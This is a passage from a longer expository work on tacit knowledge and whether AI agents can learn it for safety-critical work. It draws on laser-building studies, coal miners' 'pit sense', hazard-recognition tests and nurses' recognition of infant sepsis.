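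Participants worked through sets of 30 turns and then answered written questions, such as what output would follow a given change in the workforce. Practice made them clearly better at running the factory but no better at answering the questions. When Berry and Broadbent explained how to control the factory, participants' answers improved but their control did not. Thinking aloud had no effect by itself, but it improved control when combined with the explanation.

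An operator might therefore be skilled at a process and have nothing useful to tell a knowledge engineer. But the experiment differed from work in a real plant. Participants practised for perhaps an hour on an artificial system, whereas a kiln operator has years of experience and a crew to discuss things with. Participants also had to predict outputs, which is not quite what they had practised. Someone may know what to do next without being able to say what would happen if they chose differently.

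Penelope Sanderson (1989) pursued such doubts in *Verbalizable Knowledge and Skilled Task Performance*, using a related task in which people managed a city's transport. With enough practice, people's answers could improve along with their performance, though this also depended partly on the ideas about the system they started with. In *Insight without Awareness*, William Stanley and colleagues (1989) asked participants to write instructions for somebody else, a test closer to a knowledge engineer's work. The instructions eventually helped newcomers, but the participants' own control had improved well before they could write useful ones. Both results suggest that people's ability to describe a skill lags behind the skill itself but can partly catch up, which fits d'Agapeyeff's experience better than the original experiment does.

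In *Role of Specific Instances in Controlling a Dynamic System*, Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey (1995) found that people in the sugar factory task did well mainly in situations they had already met and handled correctly. A simple look-up table, which stores each situation with an action that worked, accounted for much of this. In Dienes and Fahey's view, the participants had accumulated examples and had no hidden rule to report, so they lacked the knowledge to answer general questions about the system.

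If this kind of skill is a store of examples, a log of situations and actions is a better place to look for it than an interview. The sugar factory is an ideal case because all the information the participants could use appeared on the screen. A statistician with a short record of workforces and outputs could work out the equation that the participants never managed to state. But a look-up table has no entry for a situation that has never occurred, so a program that copied the participants' choices without recovering the equation would do as badly as they did in new situations.

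## Building lasers and growing crystals from written instructions

People in the sugar factory experiment had to discover a skill for themselves, but physicists who wanted to copy a new laser in the early 1970s could read articles published by its inventors. Several tried to build one from written sources alone, and Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found none who had succeeded.

### How seven British laboratories copied a laser

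The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser produces a powerful infrared beam from carbon dioxide. Physicists wanted to get more power from gas lasers by raising the pressure, but this tends to make the electric discharge collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem by sending the current across the laser in pulses too short for an arc to form. Its staff had a working model early in 1968 but kept it secret until they announced it in 1970.

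The equipment for a copy of the laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler of two versions could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Two were government laboratories, including a defence laboratory he calls Grimbledon, and five were university departments. He interviewed their members, toured the laboratories, and later visited the five North American laboratories where the technique had originated.

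Most of the British physicists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. The first journal article, in June 1970, gave more detail but not enough to build from. Some physicists thought the early articles would have misled more than they helped. Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to show you have done the work but never enough for someone else to do it.

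The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Collins counted twelve such transfers, four of which involved someone moving for a long period. Personal ties often led to these contacts. One North American link began because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of someone who worked in another department of the source laboratory. Two physicists described failed attempts to learn from people who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser. Even groups that visited a laboratory with a working laser often built one that did not work, then visited or called again. Another British group built what they took to be an exact copy, could not explain why it failed, and gave up.

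No laboratory refused visitors outright, but the physicists were competing, and some answered only the questions they were asked. One said he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Withholding information this way is effective because visitors who do not know which details matter cannot ask about them.

### The length of a lead

Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) with Collins describes one of the missing details. The laser takes its pulse from a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, which is heavy and about the size of a car battery. A circuit diagram shows a line connecting the capacitor to the upper electrode, but not how long the lead should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode, but the lead was then too long and the laser did not work. In laboratories with a working laser, the capacitor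 hung upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, and visitors went home and built the same frame.

The length matters because every wire has some inductance, which slows changes in the current flowing through it. If the resistance is small, a capacitor *C* discharging through an inductance *L* takes about

(π/2) × √(LC)

to reach its peak current. A longer lead that gives the circuit four times the inductance therefore doubles the time, in a device that works only if the pulse is over before an arc can form.

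Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain why the detail went unmentioned. The bench and the frame were two traditions, and a physicist could follow either without thinking about inductance. The inventor of the frame probably did think about inductance, but people who copied the frame had no reason to see it as more than a way to hold up a heavy object. Even a helpful author has to leave out most facts about an apparatus, such as the colour of the bench, and include only those that seem important. Physicists described the difference in terms of inductance only later.

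This story depends on Collins's later accounts, because the 1974 paper does not include it. The paper does report a similar one, in which a physicist at Origin realised that another laboratory's success depended on its transformer's inductance, which people then thought insignificant. He said he could see this only because of previous experience.

Instructions can also be stricter than necessary. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. A newcomer with only the equations could not have known that the precision was unnecessary.

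These details were relational tacit knowledge, the kind people could state if they knew it was needed, and much of it was later published. One article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool, but an American laboratory that planned to follow it still phoned its authors first to check the tolerances. Collins warned that the field suited his argument unusually well, because it was so new that physicists had learned little of the necessary skill in training. The study included only seven British laboratories, some of them secretive, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty would have remained if everyone had written down all they knew. Secrecy and ignorance can both last a long time, though. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality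 factor, a measure of how slowly its vibrations die away. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

### An expert system for people who already grow crystals

Collins then tried to codify expert knowledge himself. With R. H. Green and R. C. Draper, he wrote *Where's the Expertise?* (1985), a paper on expert systems as a way of passing on knowledge. Much of his book *Artificial Experts* (1990) is about CRYSTAL, a system he and colleagues built at the University of Bath to teach people to grow specialised semiconductor crystals. They built it with APES, a ready-made tool for writing rule-based programs.

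According to Ennals, in *Book Reviews*, Collins distinguished between abstracting a craft's rules for a text or program and learning the craft itself. Collins said an expert system is based on "what experts can say about their knowledge". He argued that what experts cannot explain becomes an insoluble problem only if the system is meant for non-experts.

Suppose a program includes the rule "begin once the molten material has settled." A crystal grower knows what settled material looks like and can use the rule at once. A beginner would first need "settled" explained, which leads back to Ryle's regress. How complete and useful the program is therefore depends on what its reader already knows.

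Ennals points out that this conclusion is awkward for companies that sell expert systems, because they often want to replace scarce experts. It is just as awkward for anyone who gives an AI agent a plant's existing procedures. Those procedures may have worked well for decades because operators were reading them. If an agent reads them instead, the plant's good safety record is no longer evidence that the documents are adequate. A language model can fill some gaps from general engineering texts, but those texts would not have told anyone in 1970 where to hang the capacitor.

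### Interactional expertise and the Imitation Game

Collins never built a gravitational-wave detector, but after decades among the physicists who did, he could discuss their work with them in detail. He calls this interactional expertise, which means fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. In the interview *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), he describes the idea as a departure from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, on whose work he otherwise relies, because it separates a community's language from its practical activities.

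The test for it grew out of Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its written answers pass for a person's. *Artificial Experts* had already adapted that test to whether a machine could pass as a resident of Semipalatinsk, a city in Kazakhstan. In Collins's later version, the Imitation Game, all the players can be human. A judge who belongs to some group sends questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to, and has to identify the real member. Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* mentions that the game can also be used to compare how well minority groups are integrated into different societies.

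Collins, Robert Evans and colleagues tried the game with colour-blind people in *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006). Colour-blind players were good at passing as people with normal colour vision, having spent their lives among people who talk about colour. Players with normal vision were much worse at pretending to be colour-blind. Collins and a physicist also took the test, answering seven questions about gravitational waves, and nine physicists compared their answers. Seven could not tell which answers were whose, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

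A written safety examination for an AI agent resembles this game. An agent could pass by discussing seal failures as an experienced operator would, without showing the judge whether it could recognise one on a running pump. But much safety work consists of talk, and the colour-blind players had learned to talk convincingly about something they could not see. A supervisor who decides to shut down a unit after listening to a field operator over the radio is relying on the operator's description of what the unit looks and smells like. If Collins is right about interactional expertise, a machine could give such a supervisor good advice without being able to touch or smell the equipment. It would need the kind of immersion in conversation that Collins had.

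### Why Collins doubts language models

Collins's *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) tries to explain why language models give invented answers as fluently as true ones. A follow-up paper, *More problems of large language models* (2026), sorts their failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information. One group of failures concerns reflexivity. People usually consider whether they know enough before they make a claim, but Collins thinks language models do not. This would be a serious fault in an agent that has to decide when to call for help.

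Collins and Thorne set out the argument most fully. New knowledge first circulates in speech, within small groups of experts who trust one another, and only part of it is later written down. Language models learn mostly from the written part. Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university professor who rejected their whole approach to detection. One physicist called it professionally done, but they all decided to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and the paper and journal cited a narrow circle of people. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might pick up similar signs from sources such as citation patterns, but they think that relying on such statistics would rule out every radical new idea.

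They also ran a small experiment with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three boxes. One box holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens another box to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining box raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne told 20 language models that survivors of an apocalypse were playing the game, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 said yes. Ten people who had first heard the original puzzle and its solution answered the same question, and all ten considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, which gives milk and meat. In that case the contestant should stay with the first box.

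The difference is striking, but the comparison is rough. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and discarded four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. The models date from early 2025, so their answers are a poor guide to current systems. Collins and Thorne expected later models to pass once people had discussed the puzzle in print, and said they would attribute this to the new text rather than better reasoning. This makes their view hard to refute with any published puzzle. A fairer test would use unpublished puzzles and people who had not just been told the standard solution.

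Collins and Thorne call it overshadowing when a model is so influenced by a well-known problem that it ignores a changed detail. In one of their examples, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave a 50% chance that a cat was alive after being told that the cat was dead when it went into the box. The same mistake would be dangerous in a plant, where an agent could apply the standard remedy for high pressure after reading a note that the relief valve is out of service.

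Collins and Thorne concede that developers could soon add speech to what models learn from. They imagine placing a model among physicists to learn from their conversation, as Collins did, though it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics. They worry that uncontrolled speech would bring in rumours and fringe opinions, because the model would be outside the small groups that keep such talk in check. This is less of a concern in a plant, where the company knows who is speaking on the radio and at shift handover, but the recordings would still contain only what the crew says aloud.

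### Machines that learn what experts cannot say

The strongest reply to Collins is that if a model can observe what experts do, it may not need them to explain it. Cho, Funk and colleagues tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They gave GPT-4o written exchanges in which a young pupil makes a mistake, with replies from a novice tutor and an expert teacher, and asked it to work out the steps the experts followed. Other researchers had already written a three-step guide based on interviews with expert tutors.

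The team then asked people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to reply to pupils' mistakes. In the final sample of 456, some received the steps GPT-4o had inferred from the exchanges, some received the experts' own guide and others had no guidance. Novices given GPT-4o's steps scored closer to the experts than those given the experts' guide. Most of what the model had learned concerned how to phrase a reply. GPT-4o also graded the replies for usefulness, care and how human they sounded, and the team compared a sample of its grades with those of experienced tutors. The experiment did not measure whether pupils learned more.

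This is good evidence that knowledge doesn't have to pass through an expert's own explanation. But the tutors were replying to a few lines of text, and the model had the same lines. In the notation used earlier, *x* contained everything the expert reacted to, and there was no hidden *u*. A log of valve positions may not contain everything an operator reacts to.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for both sides in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including patents, news and fiction, with records of which ones people had accepted, voted for or given prizes. They compared how well three kinds of model could predict those decisions. The first used only checks that a computer program can carry out, the second added criteria written in words, and the third also learned directly from the texts and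 decisions. The third predicted best in every field. In peer review, creative writing and humour, the programmed checks and written criteria accounted for only 61 to 85% of the preferences that the third model could predict.

Words therefore failed to capture everything in the judgments, as Collins would expect. They captured less where more people took part, which Spangher and colleagues connect with what he calls collective tacit knowledge. But a fairly small language model had learned part of the remainder from examples, without joining any community. The team says it has not shown that this remainder is tacit knowledge. It also found that giving stated criteria more weight made models lose some of the unstated preferences, a warning for developers who plan to train an agent on a long list of safety rules. The result depends on 317 million recorded human judgments, and no plant has recorded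 anywhere near that many decisions about danger.

### From working lasers to averted accidents

In the laser study, everyone could see who had the skill, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. When Collins turned to gravitational-wave detectors in 1972, neither he nor the physicists could tell which group had succeeded, because the physicists disagreed about whether a good detector should be picking up waves at all. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge*, sees a tension here between Collins's realism about tacit knowledge and his constructivism about scientific disputes. Recognising danger is often closer to the detector case than to the laser case, because it is usually hard to see who has the skill.

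If an operator evacuates a unit and nothing explodes, the crew may never learn whether the evacuation prevented deaths or was unnecessary. Long experience does not settle the matter either. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful crew has one serious accident in 1,000 years on average and a careless crew has one in 100. The chances of getting through 20 years without an accident are

careful: e^(−20/1000) ≈ 0.98

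careless: e^(−20/100) ≈ 0.82.

A clean safety record makes it only about 1.2 times more likely that a crew is careful, so an engineer who wants to train an agent on the best crew's decisions can easily pick a lucky crew instead. Physicists who wanted to build a laser didn't have this problem, because they knew which laboratory to visit.

Missing safety knowledge is also harder to notice. When a detail was missing, the laser did not work, and the builders knew they had to phone or visit again. An agent that lacks a detail about a danger can run a plant well for months, because the detail makes no difference until the danger arises. In this respect, the laser study probably understates the problem.

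In other respects, the laser case overstates the difficulty. Operators at one plant are not usually competing with the newcomers they train, and most industrial equipment is older and better documented than a laser that few people had yet built. Once somebody works out what a warning sign means, they can explain it in a manual, as the length of the laser's lead eventually could be. But Collins and Thorne argue that new tacit knowledge keeps appearing as people try new things, and plants change too. After a pump is replaced or a pipe is rerouted, the crew may learn within weeks which readings have become misleading, while the documents still describe the old arrangement.

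## How coal miners recognise danger underground

A coal mine changes on every shift, while a plant may change every few years. As miners cut into the seam, they expose a stretch of roof that nobody has worked under before, so there is no record of how it behaves. Miners in Britain and Australia call the ability to judge such places pit sense. A 1961 BBC radio ballad described it as a miner's "only defence".

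Somerville and Abrahamsson (2003), in *Trainers and learners constructing a community of practice*, studied 20 Australian coal-mine workers and seven trainers from a mines rescue service. Aboagye-Nimo and Raiden (2016), in *Introducing Site Sense*, quote a definition of pit sense from that study. By that definition, experienced men know that a roof is bad by hearing it, by smell, and by "being uncomfortable" where they stand. The air feels heavy, and in black damp (air that has lost oxygen and gained carbon dioxide) "you'll feel the hairs move up on your legs".

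Some of these signs would be easy to record. A microphone can pick up the sound of a cracking roof, for example. It is harder to explain how a miner could detect black damp through the hairs on his legs, because the gas has no smell and nobody has shown that leg hair responds to it. Black damp contains carbon dioxide, which makes people breathe harder, so the miner may have reacted to a real change but named the wrong sign, as people did in Polanyi's shock example. An engineer who took his description literally would not know which sensor to install.

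### From a loose slab to an accident record

Coal miners can test for loose roof by striking it with a steel bar while resting the other hand on the rock. Solid roof rings, but a slab that has separated from the rock above it gives a dull, hollow sound that miners call drummy, and the hand may feel it vibrate. Miners may also notice small stones trickling down or a timber prop creaking, and remember that the roof was quieter the day before.

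US federal rules for underground coal mines turn part of this knowledge into instructions. Someone must look at the roof before work starts. If they see no danger and the roof is low enough to reach, the crew must also do "sound and vibration" tests before putting up supports. The rules specify what to do and when, but not how hollow a sound is too hollow. Like the crystal-growing rule about settled material, they help only people who already recognise the sign.

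If an examiner finds the slab and pulls it down, the mine's records might contain the words "loose roof, barred down". A later reader learns that there was a hazard and that someone removed it, but not whether the examiner saw, heard or felt it.

If the slab falls, it may enter a national database. Cullen, Matthews and Teske, in *Use of Occupational Ethnography and Social Marketing Strategies*, call the US mining accident database one of the most comprehensive in the world. Mines must even report some roof falls that hurt nobody, for instance when the rock blocks a passage. The database therefore contains some averted accidents, which the Chemical Safety Board's reports mostly lack. But if a crew heard a prop creak and left a minute before the fall, the coded entry shows rock coming down in an empty passage. A model could learn from thousands of such entries which kinds of rock and widths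 of passage are dangerous, but not what the creak meant, because nobody recorded it.

Beverly Sauer, who studies technical writing, separates pit sense from engineering experience and scientific knowledge in her article *Embodied Knowledge* (1998). For a roof, these are roughly what a miner hears, what spacing of supports has worked in earlier mines, and what rock mechanics predicts. The last two are already in words and numbers, so they are much easier to document. In *The Rhetoric of Risk*, Sauer asks what agencies lose when they rely on written documents alone, and examines how people in mining explain danger through gesture as well as speech. If a miner uses a flat hand to show how a slab tilted before it dropped, a typed transcript will omit that information.

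Changing the equipment can also remove the cues miners rely on. Miners valued timber props partly because wood creaks and splinters before it gives way. Steel supports are stronger but can fail with less warning, and a loud cutting machine can drown out the sounds of the roof. Miners who learned to listen to timber then have to learn different signs.

### How newcomers learn it

*Pit sense* (Kamoche and Maguire, 2011) is a study of miners at a British colliery. One miner called the knowledge of danger underground "just something that you picked up". Newcomers learned it by working for long periods beside people who already had it, in teams small enough for everyone to know what the others could do.

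Aboagye-Nimo and Raiden compared this with building sites, where they interviewed eight workers with between 11 and 38 years of experience. One worker, whom they call Phil, said he didn't think anyone could teach common sense, and added that "you just have to keep pointing it out to people". Pointing out hazards is a way of teaching, although Phil did not count it as one. It requires two people to be at the same hazard, and it leaves no record of what one showed the other.

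Workers on building sites and in mines also said that people learn from mistakes. An official at the colliery Kamoche and Maguire studied compared the newcomer to a toddler who touches a fire once and never again. Miners can learn this way from minor injuries, but a first mistake under a bad roof can be fatal. Vaught, Mallett and colleagues (2006) point out in *Knowledge management and transfer for mine emergency response* that mines cannot allow learning by trial and error for this reason. New miners depend instead on rules, analyses of past accidents and, if they are lucky, conversations with people who have been through an emergency.

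Miners with experience of emergencies were becoming scarce. The US coal industry employed about 221,000 workers in 1977 and about 75,000 when Vaught and colleagues wrote, and it had hired few young miners in between. By 2007, Cullen and colleagues found many very experienced miners and many very inexperienced ones, but almost none in the middle. Vaught's team collected stories from 30 mine rescue veterans to use in training. One veteran said that because mines were having fewer problems, only a handful of people would have any experience of an emergency within 10 to 15 years.

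Formal training did not fully replace older miners as teachers. Somerville and Abrahamsson started from the observation that training in safe practices had not changed accident rates. The mine workers they studied learned safety by doing their jobs, but their trainers taught it through simulations and codified practice. Cullen and colleagues add that miners distrust safety advice from anyone who has obviously never worked underground, so even correct advice may have no effect.

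### What happened when written procedures spread

Kamoche and Maguire's miners remembered a "golden age" in which managers did not challenge pit sense. They thought bureaucracy had since watered it down. The researchers nevertheless saw a blend emerging, in which miners followed formal procedures and used pit sense for the remaining uncertainties.

Managers came to accept pit sense as a way for miners to take responsibility for their own safety. According to *Introducing site sense*, they knowingly ignored practices outside the official rules. This can reflect respect for skill, but it also suits the company, which benefits from an unofficial practice while it works and can still cite the broken rule after an accident. Miners in that position have a good reason not to write down what they actually do.

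Sauer (1992), in *The engineer as rational man*, argues that the US mine safety agency's manuals and training guides assumed a "rational man" in an environment that does not behave rationally. In her view, this made it harder for miners to take charge of their own education and harder to manage risk.

Mining was extremely dangerous when miners had to rely more heavily on their senses. Cullen and colleagues report that, according to incomplete records, more than 4,000 US miners died each year in the early 1900s, compared with 64 in 2007. The workforce also shrank, but by far less than the roughly sixtyfold fall in deaths. New machinery, better ventilation and stricter laws all arrived over the same century, so the figures cannot show how much written procedures contributed.

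Procedures and tacit knowledge may also work better together than either does alone. Mascini, Bacharias and Abaaziz surveyed 265 people at a Dutch energy company. Workers who thought tacit knowledge was put to use reported fewer incidents and accidents, and informal ways of coping helped the formal safety system work. But the same people judged whether tacit knowledge was used and reported the accidents, and those who feel their company values their skill may simply remember or report fewer accidents.

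### Reading a North Sea platform

Something like pit sense exists offshore. In *Seeing danger*, Anderson, Graham and colleagues studied an ageing oil and gas platform during a major upgrade. The platform measured roughly 40 by 50 metres, and about 300 temporary construction workers had joined its normal crew of about 80. Jobs started, stopped and moved, and no one knew everything that was going on.

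The platform was full of official signs, but workers had to decide which warnings still applied. Scaffolders put red and white tape on poles at head height, then reused the poles elsewhere without removing the tape. Handwritten notices seldom carried a date, so workers judged their age by how weathered they were. Some barriers surrounded jobs that had finished, and workers who knew this walked straight through. At a barrier with no watchman, workers often shouted "hello" before crossing.

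People who have followed the job know which of these signs still apply. A camera could photograph every sign without capturing that knowledge. A model trained to treat red and white tape as a hazard would be wrong about much of the tape on this platform, and one trained on workers' movements might learn that people can ignore barriers.

Anderson and colleagues also discuss the fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Almost all the survivors had jumped into the sea, against official procedure, after smoke and flames made the planned evacuation impossible. Yet the disaster probably began with a failure of written communication. The public inquiry concluded that the night shift had most likely restarted a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve. A permit recorded the removal, but the information did not reach the night shift, who could not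 have learned it from anything they could hear or smell.

### Where pit sense fails

Miners cannot sense some of the worst dangers in a coal mine. Methane has no colour or smell and can explode when it makes up about 5 to 15% of the air. In May 2006, a cutting torch or the metal it had heated ignited methane in the Darby mine in Kentucky, killing five miners. A detector can measure methane at 1%, well below the explosive range, and US rules require crews to switch off electrical equipment at that level. Carbon monoxide also has no smell. Miners knew they could not sense these gases, so they carried flame lamps and canaries well before electronic instruments existed.

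Instruments can also improve on miners' senses for dangers that miners can already detect. From the 1990s, British collieries hung devices called tell-tales from boreholes in the roof. As the rock sags, coloured bands disappear into the hole, and anyone passing can see how far the roof has moved. The tell-tale codifies part of what an experienced miner listens for, and a newcomer can read it after a minute's explanation. It measures movement at only one spot, so a miner still has to notice a loose slab ten metres away.

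Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about the value of expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it deserves trust only when the surroundings contain regular signs and people have enough chances to learn whether they read those signs correctly. Small falls of rock are common enough to teach miners a good deal about roofs, but explosions are too rare to teach them as much about ventilation. Each time a crew works in bad ventilation without an explosion, the experience suggests that doing so is safe.

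Pit sense can also become an excuse for shortcuts. When Aboagye-Nimo and Raiden asked a builder with 38 years' experience to define common sense, he replied, "Common sense is safety, isn't it?" If safety is whatever experienced workers do, nobody can criticise the shortcuts they take. Three builders in the study disapproved of the compulsory training card because they thought it gave newcomers preconceived ideas that interfered with learning on site. They may have been right about classroom training, but the researchers had no accident figures to check this.

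Crews pass on bad habits along with skill, as happened at the KMCO plant. Somerville and Abrahamsson found that both miners and trainers reinforced unspoken ideas about masculinity. If those ideas include not making a fuss, a newcomer who learns to recognise an unsafe roof may also learn to keep working under it.

A sensible way to combine pit sense with instruments is to let miners stop work when they feel uneasy, but not let them overrule an alarm. Leaving a safe place loses some coal production, but miners who stay in a dangerous one because it feels fine can die, and they cannot feel methane before it ignites.

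### How much experience helps

Most evidence for pit sense comes from people who have it, so an independent test is valuable. *Recognizing Mine Site Hazards* (Eiter, Bellanca and colleagues, 2018) describes such a test by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). US rules require a "competent person" to examine mine workplaces for hazards but give little guidance on what makes someone competent.

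The researchers made 32 panoramic photographs of a surface limestone mine. Eight contained no hazards, and the other 24 contained 101 hazards in total, such as an uncovered hole in the floor or a driver without a seat belt. The team staged 58 of the hazards at the mine and enhanced or created the rest by editing the photographs. Each of 49 participants stood inside a circular screen about ten metres across, wearing glasses that tracked their eyes. They had up to two minutes per picture and pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard.

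| Group | Participants | Average years in mining | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety professionals | 12 | 20.3 | 61% |
| Experienced miners | 11 | 13.8 | 56% |
| Inexperienced miners | 12 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Mining students | 14 | 0.7 | 47% |

The best individual found 78% of the hazards, while earlier researchers had set 90% as the standard for mastery. The group with over a decade more experience found only about six percentage points more, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the gap between safety professionals and students was statistically significant. The groups were small, and anyone with more than two years in a mining job counted as experienced, so a larger study might find a clearer effect.

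This was only a partial test of pit sense, because the pictures had no sound, smell or vibration, and a limestone quarry has no coal-mine roof. But *Identify the Influence of Risk Attitude, Work Experience, and Safety Training* (Eiter and Bellanca, 2020) cites a separate study in which underground coal workers recognised only 43% of the hazards they were shown. It also cites evidence that miners who have not recently worked underground are less likely to recognise a dangerous roof, which suggests that the skill fades or goes out of date.

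The NIOSH scores count hazards found and take no account of false alarms. Someone can therefore score well by being better at telling danger from safety, or merely by pressing the button more readily. Signal detection theory separates the two by calculating

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and a higher d′ means a better ability to tell the difference. Suppose, with an invented value, that students and safety professionals both had a d′ of 1.5. The students' 47% would then go with false alarms at about 6% of harmless spots, and the professionals' 61% with about 11%. Greater caution alone could produce the whole gap.

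Eiter and Bellanca's second analysis of the same participants makes this more plausible. They asked people how comfortable they would feel taking risks such as climbing onto a conveyor belt to fetch a dropped wrench without first locking the belt. Those who were less comfortable with these risks tended to find more hazards, though the correlation was weak, at 0.28. People who said they had been trained on specific hazards did not score significantly better than those who had not.

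The results also matter for anyone paying experienced workers to label photographs for a safety model. An average experienced miner in this test would leave 44% of the hazards unlabelled. If two such miners missed hazards independently, together they would miss about 19% (0.44²). But participants found about 80% of hazards involving machinery, hand tools or hoisting, and fewer than half of those involving fire or electricity. They found the one explosion hazard least often. Eiter and colleagues suggest that people recognise the hazards they meet often and those that trainers emphasise. If each miner had only a 30% chance of spotting a rare type of hazard, two working independently would still miss 49% (0.7²) of those hazards, and the model would learn from their labels to classify those scenes as safe.

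## Warning signs that nurses and reactor operators do not write down

Miners who tried to explain pit sense talked about hairs moving on their legs. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues got more usable answers by asking experts about one occasion when they had recognised a danger, then going through it step by step. They developed this interview, the Critical Decision Method, in the 1980s with officers who commanded firefighters. It builds on the critical incident technique, which John Flanagan published in 1954.

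### Going back over one incident

*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes an interview that starts with the expert choosing a real incident, preferably from the past three months, in which a less experienced person might have failed. Incidents in which the expert made a mistake are also useful. The expert tells the whole story with few interruptions, often drawing a map. The interviewer then goes back over the story to build a timeline of what happened and what information the expert had at each point.

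Next, the interviewer asks about the moments when the expert's understanding changed or another action was possible. The questions cover what the expert saw or heard, what the goal was, what else someone could have done, and whether the situation resembled an earlier one. One fire commander had ordered a crowd back because he remembered a billboard that crashed into the street when its supports burned away.

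The interviewer also asks how a less experienced officer might have acted differently and where mistakes are most likely. Experts often leave out what seems obvious to them, and they notice it more easily when they imagine someone who doesn't know it.

The method depends on a theory about how experts decide. Klein's fire commanders rarely reported comparing options. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, and a usual response came to mind with it. If they had time, they imagined carrying it out before giving the order. The interviewers therefore focus on what experts noticed and avoid asking them to justify their choices. Asking for a particular example also suits people whose skill is largely a store of examples, as it seemed to be in the sugar factory experiments.

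The same theory implies that the method works worst for the fastest decisions. Klein and MacGregor found it particularly hard to obtain the cues behind quick recognition, because experts are less conscious of them. They learned more from decisions that gave the expert time to think.

### A baby who looked wrong

Newborn babies in intensive care can develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kahneman and Klein report that experienced nurses could detect these infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how. Beth Crandall and her colleagues used the Critical Decision Method to find out how the nurses did it. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) reports that the project interviewed 19 nurses, and retells an incident from it.

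An experienced nurse was supervising a trainee near the end of a shift. As she walked past an incubator, she noticed that the baby's colour was off, its skin mottled and its belly slightly rounded. The chart showed an unstable temperature. The baby's heel was still bleeding several minutes after a prick for a blood sample. The trainee said the baby seemed sleepy. The nurse told the doctor they were "in big trouble", and he immediately started antibiotics and ordered cultures, tests that try to grow bacteria from a sample.

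The trainee noticed that the baby's temperature had dropped at each of four readings. She thought the baby was getting cold, so she turned up the heat in the incubator. The experienced nurse considered the same readings along with the baby's appearance and concluded that the baby was getting sick.

An AI system that read only the chart would have had the four temperatures but nothing about the skin, belly or heel. If it had learned from the trainee's actions, it would have recommended more heat. Automatic controllers in industrial plants can make the same mistake. When a tank develops a small leak, the controller opens the inlet valve slightly wider and the level stays normal. An operator who watches only the level will miss the leak, which shows in the valve's position.

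Klein and colleagues looked for patterns in more than 1,000 incidents, most of them from earlier interviews. In these incidents, people often had to see the whole situation differently before they could tell what counted as a discrepancy. The nurse was worried at first glance, and this made her look at the chart. An older theory held that people realise there is a problem once small discrepancies add up past a threshold. Software that adds up deviations from normal works more like the older theory.

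A situation can also become dangerous before anything has gone wrong. When the wind picks up, firefighters in a burning forest may have to retreat even though no flames threaten them yet. One firefighter described setting "an egg timer in my mind" when progress was slower than expected, and deciding to withdraw if conditions kept getting worse. A record of the fire's position would not explain his decision, because he was reacting to how little room for error was left.

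### From nurses' stories to training material

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's *Critical Decision Method* (1993) reports that 25 of the 70 cues the nurses in the study had used to recognise infection correctly were missing from the medical literature. These included changes in muscle tone, swelling and problems with clotting, such as the heel that kept bleeding. According to Kahneman and Klein, a few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. For example, an adult with an infection usually runs a fever, but this baby was getting colder.

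Most of the missing cues were relational tacit knowledge. Nurses could describe a cue such as swelling, but these cues had stayed out of the literature because nobody had asked nurses in a way that brought them up. In 1991, Crandall and a colleague turned the findings into an instruction manual on early signs of sepsis. Klein and MacGregor mention a similar project with paramedics, who could recognise heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared. Their cues became the basis for a training video, which can show a patient's appearance better than a written list can. More recently, *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, by Saravanan, Jones and colleagues, describes using interviews of this kind to plan simulated cases that teach nursing students to recognise sepsis in adults.

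A second study of neonatal nurses shows more precisely what the textbooks lacked. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) examined how nurses recognise necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection in which part of a baby's bowel dies. It killed an estimated 20 to 40% of the babies who developed it. Militello's team interviewed 14 nurses who averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care and five who averaged two.

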